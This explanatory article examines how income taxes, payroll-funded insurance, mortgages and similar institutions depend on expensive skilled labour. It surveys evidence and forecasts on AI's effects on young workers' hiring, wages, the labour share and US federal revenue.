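# Legal and fiscal institutions that depend on human cognitive labor being scarce

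## What does it mean for an institution to depend on scarce cognitive labor?

Income taxes, social insurance, pensions, mortgage lending and professional licensing all developed in economies where skilled mental work, such as analyzing a company's accounts, was expensive and only people could do it. Artificial intelligence now does a growing share of this work for much less, and economists, lawyers and investors have begun to ask which of these institutions would still function if the price of such work fell sharply.

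CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) brought this question to a wide public in February 2026. The investment-research firm wrote it as an imaginary market memo from June 2028, when unemployment is above 10 percent and well-paid professionals are struggling with their mortgages. Fortune (2026) described it as a viral "thought exercise", and the firm called it a scenario, not a prediction. The firm claims in the memo that people designed every institution in the economy for a world of scarce human intelligence. That claim is too broad to test as stated, because an institution can depend on scarce mental work heavily or hardly at all, and in different ways.

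Cognitive labor is paid work whose main product is information, judgment or decisions, such as law, accounting, programming, analysis and clerical work. It is scarce as long as anyone who wants more of it must pay a substantial price, which here is the wage of skilled workers. Exposure is the degree to which AI could do an occupation's tasks, while displacement is the actual loss of jobs or hours because AI does the work. An occupation can be highly exposed for years while everyone in it stays employed. Pay can also fall without layoffs, which reduces the tax collected on wages.

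The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits; the rest goes to the owners of capital. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts employers' contributions to benefit plans as pay, leaves out government and nonprofit bodies, and credits the self-employed with the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. The bureau's revised figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 52.8 percent, the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

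### Why a cheaper substitute caps a wage

Suppose an analyst at an American company earns $150,000 a year gathering figures, building forecasts and writing reports. Then an AI system becomes available that can produce equally good reports for a total of $30,000 a year. Her employer might pay her $30,000, or a little more to avoid the trouble of switching, but it has no reason to pay $150,000. She can't get her old salary from a rival either, because the rival can buy the same system. That salary reflected the cost of finding someone similar to replace her, and her employer no longer needs to find such a person.

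*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) describes the cost at which a machine can do a job as a "ceiling" on the competitive wage for that job. The ceiling falls as machines get cheaper. If their cost halves every two years, a machine that costs c today will cost c₀ after 2 × log₂(c/c₀) years, so a $1 billion machine would cost $1,000 in about 40 years. At the same rate, the analyst's ceiling would drop from $30,000 to $15,000 in two years.

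*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the most developed version of the argument. It models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing capacity ("compute"). In the long run, a person's wage settles at or somewhat below A × CEU. CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the amount of compute needed to replicate the most computationally demanding work that person can do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Wages stay above zero because workers free up compute for other uses. But they stop rising as compute and total output grow, so labor's share of output falls toward zero.

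A mortgage lender depends on the borrower's own pay not falling, while a government that relies on wage taxes and whose spending grows with national income depends on labor's share of that income not falling. In the long run of Restrepo's model, average wages are higher than before but labor's share is smaller, so the lender might be repaid while the government runs short.

The vanishing labor share is a distant limit. By Restrepo's rough figures, the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, while replicating all human work would take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for each of billions of people. Compute would have to grow at least a thousandfold to match that. But one analyst's pay is capped as soon as a product can do her job.

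There are several ways around the ceiling, and some are better than others.

The usual hope is that demand will grow, since companies may order many more reports once they are cheap. More orders alone do not help the analyst, because AI can fill them at the same $30,000. They do help if a compute shortage raises the price of AI, or if each report still needs something only a person can supply, such as an hour with the client. Her work then shifts to that hour, which may pay well. History supports the optimists. Korinek and Juelfs cite an estimate that 63.5 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. But they argue that in the past there was always some work only humans could do, and no economic law guarantees that there always will be. The effect on wages also depends on which tasks are automated. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*,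 a reply to Restrepo, point to evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert part of a job.

Customers sometimes want a human to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is what the audience pays to see. Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. These jobs keep wages up only if people can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine has a better record, and have enough income to pay for that preference. Restrepo doubts the preference would survive if machines were much better, suggesting that parents wouldn't refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child just because a computer made it. The law can also require a human, for example through licensing, even if customers don't want one.

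AI may also cost more than the people it would replace. Thompson and colleagues argue that on many tasks AI still costs orders of magnitude more than a person. They cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that hiring people would remain cheaper for decades even if automation costs halved every year. That result probably doesn't apply well to work that already consists of text and figures. The argument is stronger for physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's model so that manual tasks need far more compute than mental ones, and finds that people can go on doing the manual tasks for a very long time, which keeps labor's share of income positive. A displaced analyst could then move to manual work, though probably not at a salary of $150,000.

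Trade theory holds that even a country worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something, and so always finds a trading partner. Korinek and Juelfs accept this but point out that the theory does not guarantee the weaker party a living from the exchange, so the popular objection based on it fails.

Their own worry is economic redundancy, their term for the point at which a machine costs less than it takes to keep a worker alive. An institution can be in serious trouble long before that. Thirty thousand dollars is above subsistence, and the analyst may well find other work at twice as much, but her mortgage payment is the same as when she earned $150,000.

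### Whom the salary supports

Many people and institutions have a stake in the analyst's pay. The federal government and most states tax it. She and her employer both pay the payroll taxes that fund Social Security and Medicare, the federal programs for retirement income and for medical care in old age. Her employer also pays into the state's unemployment insurance fund, and both of them contribute to her retirement account and to a health plan that also covers sicker colleagues. She owes a bank for her mortgage, and she may also have a student loan or pay child support that a court set according to her earnings. She spends some of her pay at shops and restaurants near her office.

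When the company replaces her, $30,000 a year goes to the AI supplier, which spends some of it on chips, electricity and its own staff. The employer keeps the other $120,000 as profit until competitors force it to cut prices. All of the money still goes to someone, but the recipients pay different taxes at different rates and have no obligation to her bank.

Her case shows three ways an institution can depend on the old price of mental work. It can tax wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe labor income as the primary source of revenue for tax systems in advanced economies, with consumption taxes in a supporting role. An institution can also collect insurance or pension contributions from wages, so that if the wages stop, it loses income and may owe the same person benefits in the same month. Or it can lend or award money based on someone's expected future wages, as a bank does with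 a thirty-year mortgage or a court does when it compensates an injured person for a lost career.

The remaining kind of dependence is on the price of her work, not on her taxes or loan payments. Some institutions rely on the cost of expert effort to keep quality up or demand down. A week of her time costs roughly $3,000. Suppose a homeowner needs a week's analysis to challenge a property tax assessment. At that price only owners with large bills will bother, and the appeals office can manage with a small staff. If AI does the same analysis for about $600, the office may face several times as many appeals, even if nobody's wage falls. The high price used to screen out many appeals. The thick, careful report also helped with screening, because it was decent evidence that someone competent had spent a week on the case.

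### An assumption that nobody wrote down

The assumption that skilled people will remain expensive is implicit in numbers that people chose because those numbers worked, and no statute states it. Legislators set a payroll tax rate, but the wages it will apply to appear only in a forecast. A lender's rulebook caps the ratio of debt to income, using this year's income. An appeals office has a form and a deadline but no limit on volume, because it has never needed one.

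*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of reliance is hard to notice because "we have never seen its absence". It holds that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human labor and thinking, and that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to heed its citizens. A pension formula's reliance on wages is hard to notice for the same reason. Officials and lenders have plenty of experience with recessions, in which wages dip and recover, but very little with a skilled wage that drops and stays down across a whole country.

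This does not mean that everything is at risk. The Body Problem's *Scarcity Was the Operating System*, an essay that makes the same sweeping case as CitriniResearch, puts individual income and payroll taxes at about 85 percent of federal revenue. That figure overstates the reliance on wages, because the individual income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and business profits. Institutions came to rely on well-paid office work as such work grew, without anyone having to design them for it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, traces unemployment insurance, public pensions and the rest of the welfare state to the upheavals of industrialization and the fear of socialist revolution. Their founders had factory workers in mind.

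### Institutions that would not need the old price

Korinek and Juelfs call for "institutions that do not depend on the market value of labor". They start from a gap in the insurance market, where workers can insure a house against fire but cannot buy a policy against their whole profession losing its value. Social insurance is the remaining option because savings would not be enough. The median American family's net worth covers about two years of income, and 47 percent of families had no stake in the stock market in 2019.

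They would stop making benefits conditional on work, since forcing people into jobs that produce little wastes their time. They would also start a small universal basic income now, paid unconditionally to everyone, and tie it to the growth of non-labor national income so that it rises automatically as income moves away from wages. They would shift taxes toward land, pollution and windfall gains from the new technology. They concede that existing, targeted programs do more good per dollar for now. In 2022, paying every American $1,000 a month would have used up nearly all federal revenue.

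One of their arguments works less well for the analyst. They show that unconditional payments raise wages, because some people choose to work less and employers must then bid for those who remain. But where AI's price sets the wage, an employer short of analysts buys more AI instead of raising pay.

The larger dispute is over whether people would be willing to share the wealth. Korinek and Juelfs reason that machines able to make labor redundant would produce so much that sharing it should be easy in principle. In Carvalho's darkest scenario, GDP could shrink dramatically if AI and robots replace people, and elites who no longer need other people's work would have no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as an unlikely extreme, but it is still a reason to build the institution while workers have bargaining power, as Korinek and Juelfs also recommend.

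### Four questions about fragility

Most institutions will never face the extreme case. When the price of mental work falls only partway, the answers to four questions largely show which institutions are fragile and which are sturdy.

1. How much of it rests on cognitive wages? A payroll tax that stops at a certain salary loses nothing when an executive far above the line takes a modest pay cut. It loses a lot when thousands of analysts below the line do.
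2. Does it gain when income moves to capital? If the analyst's $120,000 turns into profit, a pension fund that owns shares in her employer gets some of it back. Her state's unemployment insurance fund does not.
3. How fast can its rules change? A bank can tighten its standards for next month's applicants, but it is stuck with the thirty-year loans it has already made. A tax rate has to wait for a legislature.
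4. Who covers a shortfall? A national government that borrows in its own currency can carry a deficit for years while it decides what to do. A city usually has to cut services or raise other taxes within a budget cycle or two, and an appeals office with too many cases just gets slower, so that the people waiting in line bear the cost.

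## Is cognitive labor already becoming less scarce?

American employers have cut back on hiring young people for office work that AI can do, while established professionals have mostly kept their jobs and salaries. Economists disagree about how much of the cutback is due to AI.

The effect on tax revenue and loan repayment depends heavily on which workers are affected and how. If the company that employs the $150,000 analyst stops hiring juniors, the tax authority loses little this year, because juniors earn little, but in fifteen years there will be fewer well-paid analysts to tax and lend to. If the company freezes her pay instead, her tax payments slowly shrink relative to prices, but she can still cover a fixed mortgage. If it dismisses her, her taxes, insurance contributions and loan payments may all stop within a few months.

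### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on new entrants comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP, a company that handles payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. The three Stanford economists first published the study in August 2025 and updated it in August 2026. They follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees under 70 in any month. They use a second panel of firms, starting in January 2018, to check what was happening before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

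Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure exposure in two ways. For their main measure, they use other researchers' ratings, produced with OpenAI's GPT-4, of how far a language model could do each task in O*NET, the US government's catalog of what people in each occupation do. They combine the ratings for each occupation and sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Their other measure is the Anthropic Economic Index, which records which O*NET tasks people bring to Anthropic's model Claude and whether Claude does the task for them or helps them do it.

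Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (89 instead of 110 for every 100 young workers at the start). This does not mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. The same calculation on data to July 2025 gave a shortfall of 15 percent.

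Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent, well within the range for less exposed work. Employment grew about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a steep fall in their employment has little effect on the total.

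Most of the young people missing from these jobs were never hired. After 2022, workers of every age became less likely to leave their jobs, and the decline was at least as large for young people in highly exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed ones, so the difference between the two groups came from hiring.

Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. For each standard deviation increase in this kind of use, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell roughly 10 percent more, an effect that shrinks steadily with age. Among workers in their forties, employment rose about 2 percent for each standard deviation increase in use where Claude mostly assists. The drop among young workers was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

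### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Several other explanations fit at least part of the pattern.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Expensive credit discourages hiring, so higher rates could explain the fall in young workers' employment. To test this, the study adjusts for how strongly each occupation has reacted to interest rates in the past. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth before the adjustment, and 17.8 after it. Some work that is very sensitive to rates, such as construction, is hardly exposed to AI. The economists acknowledge that their sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects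 industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected law firms or software companies. But the gap also kept widening after rates stabilized and then fell.

Employers may have hired too many office workers during the pandemic, but correcting for that would not easily explain the whole decline in young employment. In the panel that starts in 2018, young employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, climbed about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since dropped about 30 points. By November 2022, the drop had roughly reversed the earlier rise. Over-hiring can explain the other 17 points only if employers kept correcting for more than three years after the excess was gone. The results also barely change without computer occupations, where over-hiring was a common complaint.

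Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the 18-point gap to 9 points. In the panel that starts in 2021, the gap drops from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. The effects of education and AI exposure are hard to separate because more exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35 percent graduates. The adjusted figures are the better guide to AI's effect if graduates have struggled because the pandemic disrupted their education, but they understate it if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Education can't be the full explanation, however, because employment of young workers also fell in exposed occupations that few graduates enter.

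The ADP firms also differ from the national economy because they are larger than average and more of their employees do exposed work. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a large household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. The Stanford figure is therefore a reasonable guide to offices but a poor one to the national economy.

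Critics often cite the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center that tracks the labor market, against the idea that AI is transforming work. In the Tax Foundation article *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu summarizes the Lab's analysis as showing workforce changes similar to those that came with earlier technologies such as the personal computer. He considers the case for AI as the main cause of slow entry-level hiring weak. The Yale result is less of a challenge to the Stanford study than it may seem, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it in support of their finding that AI has not caused widespread job loss, and a change that mainly affects workers under 26 would hardly show in the economy's overall mix of jobs.

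A cruder measure gives a larger number. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study the workforce, that the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than its 2005–2019 trend would imply. The two groups attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring, not to layoffs, and caution that interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may have contributed. Extending an old trend for seven years is weak evidence, and a stronger sign is that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

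White-collar hiring may be picking up again. Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) reports that professional and business services gained about 70,000 jobs in October. But the sector's employment barely changed in November, so the October gain may have been a one-time increase.

### Graduates, new and established

The unemployment rate for Americans aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree was 2.4 percent in November 2026, down from 2.9 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The rate for all workers fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent over the same year. The number of people with jobs barely changed, from 163.8 million to 163.6 million, and the overall rate fell because fewer people were looking for work.

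Recent graduates do worse. According to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures reported in FingerLakes1's *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), 5.2 percent of graduates aged 22 to 27 were unemployed in the third quarter of 2026. That was the lowest rate in more than a year, but it had been 3.6 percent in March 2019. Another 42.5 percent were underemployed, meaning they worked in occupations that generally don't require a degree. The bank cautions that these jobs don't necessarily pay badly, and some graduates use them as a first step.

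Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, when they expected AI use at work to be widespread enough to have an effect. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike in June, July or August compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to either group. Counting those who wanted a job but were not searching for one made the graduates' rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

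Their finding and the Stanford one can both be true. A graduate who fails to become a junior analyst and sells phones instead is missing from the payrolls of exposed occupations but is never unemployed. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, likewise finds job growth in the occupations that young graduates tend to fill, and only a slight rise in underemployment over three years. The government still collects payroll tax from the phone seller. The bigger loss is the career she didn't start and the training that would have made her a senior analyst.

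There is some evidence, though not much, that established workers are losing jobs. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) asked AI models how much of each occupation's work AI could do at successive stages of its development. They then compared Current Population Survey data from the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. Occupations whose exposure had risen more had lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours, and the link was stronger for workers over 50 and for those under 30. The survey is not designed to represent individual occupations, so these results are less reliable than those from payroll records covering millions of people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention a Californian study of unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. National data do not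 yet show a loss of senior professionals. If one occurred, the 2.4 percent unemployment rate would be one of the first figures to rise.

### Has pay fallen?

Average hourly pay in the private sector rose 3.0 percent in the year to November 2026, but that average covers everyone from cooks to lawyers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little change in inflation-adjusted base pay in exposed jobs. Among people who stayed with the same firm, those with more exposed work got slightly smaller raises, whatever their age. Starting pay for young hires had no clear relationship with exposure. This is what one would expect in the short run if employers hire fewer people rather than cut salaries. But ADP's base-pay figures leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which make up the largest part of pay in the best-paid exposed jobs. For example, a bank could halve its analysts' bonuses without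 changing the study's results.

Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using the Anthropic index to identify those where people use AI heavily. They estimate that real wage growth in these occupations was 6.7 percent lower after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The loss comes to $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Wage growth was 10.7 percent lower for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 percent lower for service workers, with no significant effect on top earners.

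The studies may conflict partly because they cover different workers. Edlich and Slok average over everyone in an occupation, so they could easily miss a fall in hiring among the youngest, while ADP's firms include relatively few shops and restaurants. Even so, a 24 percent loss for service workers within about two years is large enough to need confirmation from payroll records. If Edlich and Slok are right, income tax revenue is fairly safe for now, because top earners pay most of it. Payroll tax revenue would fall more, because those taxes apply from the first dollar of wages.

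### When cheaper services mean more jobs

If AI does only part of a job, lower prices can increase the number of people who do the rest. If AI cuts the time an agent spends on a call from ten minutes to six, a call center keeps all its agents only if the number of calls rises by two thirds. If labor is the only cost and the center passes on the whole saving, this happens when customers spend as much on calls in total as before. The center adds jobs only if customers spend more in total when the price falls, which economists call elastic demand, or a price elasticity above one.

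Demand for financial analysis might rise a lot as it gets cheaper, since companies can always find more questions to ask. A cheaper helpline probably wouldn't increase demand for router support as much, because routers wouldn't break more often.

The best-measured evidence for elastic demand comes from the ADP records, where employment of experienced workers grew about 10 percent in the most exposed occupations. In the occupations where Claude mainly assists people, workers over 40 gained the most. Elastic demand would produce these gains, but the study doesn't measure firms' prices or output, so it can't show that cheaper services caused them.

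Call centers offer evidence that some cognitive labor is already becoming less scarce. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts global headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight, and the most recent drop was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call center employment used to grow in step with other office work. Since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or shrunk while other office jobs kept growing, which makes a general slump an unlikely explanation. Among the workers who move on, only 10.8 percent reach technical support, customer success (helping clients get more out of a product), or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go to other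 customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

Some observers see the same industry as proof that AI creates jobs, but relocation probably explains at least some of its growth in the Philippines. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes Slok, Apollo's chief economist, as saying that the technology is fueling the industry's expansion overseas. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, describes a Philippine outsourcing sector that is still growing. But a job that moves from Ohio to Manila adds nothing to global employment, and Revelio's global total is falling, with the decline having begun in high-income countries. An American state collects no payroll tax on a job in Manila, whether the job was relocated or newly created.

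### The labor share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the labor share, which covers only businesses, fell to a record low of 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The Commerce Department measures pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this share is now below half, and that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of the country's income.

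Muresianu's estimate is much less alarming, with workers receiving around 70 percent of net income since 1940. Net income leaves out production taxes and depreciation, the cost of replacing equipment as it wears out. Suppose an economy earns $100, pays workers $50, spends $20 replacing worn-out equipment and owes $8 in production taxes. Labor's share is 50 percent of gross income and about 69 percent of net income. If the economy then switches to equipment that wears out sooner, so that depreciation rises to $25 and pay falls to $47, labor's gross share drops by three points but its net share rises slightly, to 70 percent. Data centers full of short-lived chips could have this effect.

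So a record low in the gross labor share does not prove that owners have gained at workers' expense, and neither series shows that AI is the cause. A government that taxes wages more heavily than profits still has reason to worry about the gross figure, because money spent on replacing chips is not taxed as wages and firms can usually deduct it from taxable profits.

### How much work AI may displace

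The measured changes are small next to the forecasts. RAND, an American policy research organization, uses an estimate that AI will displace 10 to 15 percent of working hours over 15 years. About 164 million Americans work, so that equals the hours of 16 to 25 million people, or 1.1 to 1.6 million a year if spread evenly. Even if AI had caused the entire shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, it would equal about one year of displacement at that rate.

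Displaced hours are not the same as lost jobs, since an analyst who no longer builds spreadsheets may spend the time with clients.

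## How much would a national government lose if AI replaced highly paid work?

Taxes on pay bring in between two thirds and three quarters of US federal revenue, so the government would lose a great deal if AI replaced highly paid workers and they found no other paid work. Most published estimates nevertheless show AI improving federal finances. These estimates mostly treat AI's output as an addition to today's wages, while RAND's researchers examine what happens if those wages disappear.

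### Where federal revenue comes from

RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh 2026) reports that 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 came from individual and payroll taxes. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), also from RAND, puts the share from taxes on labor at about two thirds.

Both numbers can be right because the 84 percent includes the income tax on investments and business profits, while the two thirds covers only the tax on pay. Price and Suresh describe both individual income taxes and payroll taxes as coming from labor income, which is true of the payroll tax but only partly of the income tax.

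A Brookings paper on tax policy for the age of AI gives a third figure for the share of federal tax revenue that comes from pay, about three quarters, based on 2023 data in a report to Congress. According to Global Government Forum's *AI's displacement of workers necessitates 'ambitious fiscal innovation', says US think tank*, the individual income tax makes up about 49 percent of federal tax revenue in that report. If income and payroll taxes together bring in about 84 percent, payroll taxes bring in about 35 percent. About 65 percent of the income tax would then have to come from pay to match RAND's two thirds, and about 80 percent to match the Brookings figure. Part of the difference probably comes from how to count people like the owner of a small accounting firm, whose income is partly pay for her own work and partly profit.

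Income tax rates rise with income, so well-paid people's share of income tax is larger than their share of wages. Price and Suresh therefore expect the loss of high-paid office jobs to have a disproportionate effect on revenue.

### The tax on one analyst's job

We can use the $150,000 analyst to estimate how much of the lost tax the government could collect from someone else. If she is single, has no children, takes the standard deduction and puts nothing into a retirement account, she can deduct $16,100 in 2026, which leaves $133,900 of taxable income. She pays 10 percent on the first $12,400, 12 percent on the part up to $50,400, 22 percent on the part up to $105,700 and 24 percent on the rest, or about $24,700 in total. She and her employer also each pay 7.65 percent of her salary in Social Security and Medicare taxes, or $22,950 between them. The federal government therefore collects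 about $48,000 a year from her job, which is 30 percent of the $161,000 she costs her employer in salary and payroll tax.

Now the employer replaces her with an AI system that costs $30,000. After paying for the system, the employer saves $120,000 in salary and about $11,500 in payroll tax. If it keeps all of this as profit, it owes 21 percent corporate tax, or about $28,000. The government collects $20,000 a year less than it did from her job, a loss of 42 percent.

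Shareholders may owe tax on the same profit when the company pays dividends or they sell their shares. The top rate on long-term gains is 23.8 percent. If the company paid out everything at once to shareholders in the top bracket, the government would get another $25,000 and come out slightly ahead. That rarely happens. As Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* points out, retirement accounts and charitable endowments own much of the country's capital, and the law exempts them from most of this tax. Other investors can put off the tax on gains for as long as they hold their shares. If shareholders pay 9 percent on average, as several economists assume, the government gets about $37,000 in place of the original $48,000.

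Competition could leave no extra profit to tax. If every rival buys the same system and cuts its prices, the savings go to customers. Customers do not pay tax on the money they save, and the United States has no federal sales tax on what they buy with it. The government recovers some revenue only when this extra spending becomes another company's profit or another worker's pay.

Her next job matters just as much. If she finds work at $60,000, she and her new employer pay about $14,000 in federal tax. With the $28,000 of corporate tax from her old employer, the government is only $6,000 short. Including the shareholders' 9 percent, it collects slightly more than before. There is more income to tax because the economy now has both the reports that AI writes and whatever she produces in her new job.

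The result also depends on the salary she lost. The table repeats the calculation for a call-center agent and a salaried senior lawyer, assuming in both cases that the AI costs one fifth of the salary, the employer keeps the saving, and the worker finds no other job. It leaves out taxes on shareholders.

| Worker replaced | Federal tax on the job | Corporate tax on the saving | Share of the tax lost |
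|---|---|---|---|
| Call-center agent, $35,000 | $7,400 | $6,400 | 13% |
| Analyst, $150,000 | $47,700 | $27,600 | 42% |
| Senior lawyer, $600,000 | $217,000 | $105,000 | 52% |

The agent pays very little income tax, so the corporate tax nearly replaces the tax revenue from the job. Most of the lawyer's salary falls in the 35 percent bracket, which is a higher rate than any company pays on its profit.

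### If the wages disappear

Price and Suresh built four scenarios by varying whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. They used a budget model to estimate income, payroll and corporate taxes in a hypothetical economy where AI replaces all human labor and in a transition where it replaces 10 percent of the workforce.

In the scenarios with monopoly prices, most of the pay for work that AI replaces becomes business profit. Price and Suresh conclude that the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double for the government to collect as much from those profits as it did from the wages. The increase would be a little smaller in the analyst's case, where a corporate rate of about 36 percent would replace the tax on her job, or about 30 percent if shareholders pay their 9 percent too.

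The government would lose more revenue if AI companies sold at cost. Many firms would face competitors using cheap AI and would make little or no profit, so corporate tax receipts would fall along with taxes on pay. If the displaced workers also stayed unemployed, they would spend less, and the businesses they bought from would pay less tax.

Even if all the workers found jobs at similar pay, Price and Suresh expect a fiscal shock equivalent to a recession. That is serious, but a national government can manage it by borrowing until the workers are back in jobs. In the scenarios without new jobs, the loss does not end.

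Full displacement is an extreme case, useful mainly for showing the direction of the effects. The 10 percent scenario is closer to the 10 to 15 percent of working hours that RAND expects AI to displace over 15 years. Wenger expects lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals to lose the most. Displacement spread over 15 years is much easier to absorb than the same amount over two years, because many people in a shrinking profession will retire and fewer young people will enter it.

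### If AI adds new income

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, reach a much more optimistic result. They start from projections by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. The CBO already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector over the next decade, or about 1 percent in total. It projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056.

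Dynan and colleagues then add larger effects of AI in four scenarios but do not say how likely each one is. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labor and capital produces.

| Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years, compared with the CBO's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
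| 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points of GDP lower |
| 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 49 points lower |
| 0.5 points | 2 percent | The top fifth | 49 points lower |
| 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49 points lower |

Debt still grows in all four cases, to roughly 135 percent of GDP when everyone gains and 125 percent in the other three, according to an interview about the paper from Harvard's graduate school of arts and sciences.

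Very little of the improvement comes from taxes. Of the 39 points in the scenario where everyone gains, 30 come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy, 7 from the effects of higher GDP and higher interest rates on the existing debt, and 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. Faster growth raises revenue by only 0.14 percent of GDP after three decades, although the government collects more dollars when incomes grow and some people move into higher tax brackets.

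The 30 points depend on rules and forecasting conventions that Congress could easily override. Social Security benefits for people who have already retired rise with prices, so they fall behind when wages grow faster. Dynan and colleagues also project that the spending Congress sets each year, on things like defense and research, will fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056, though such spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for decades. They warn that the improvement "may prove at least partly illusory" if lawmakers act as they have in the past.

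Debt falls by 10 more points when the top fifth of households gets all the extra income, because those households pay more tax on each dollar. The CBO estimates that federal taxes took 25.9 percent of their income in 2022, compared with 20.6 percent for all households.

Job losses do not add to the fall in debt that Dynan and colleagues project, because debt also falls by 49 points in their scenario where nobody loses a job. Gordon and Patel, in the Tax Policy Center commentary *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, instead read the paper as showing that debt falls most when AI costs workers their jobs. In the third scenario, Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up for the lost work, by working longer hours or becoming more skilled, and that GDP is unchanged. They acknowledge that debt would fall by less if the lost work reduced GDP.

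The Budget Lab at Yale studied only revenue, and only through 2030. According to *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, TaxProf Blog's summary of the July 2026 study by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn, rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, or 3.3 percent. The gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, so the shift from wages to profits would leave revenue roughly $200 billion lower that year than it would otherwise be.

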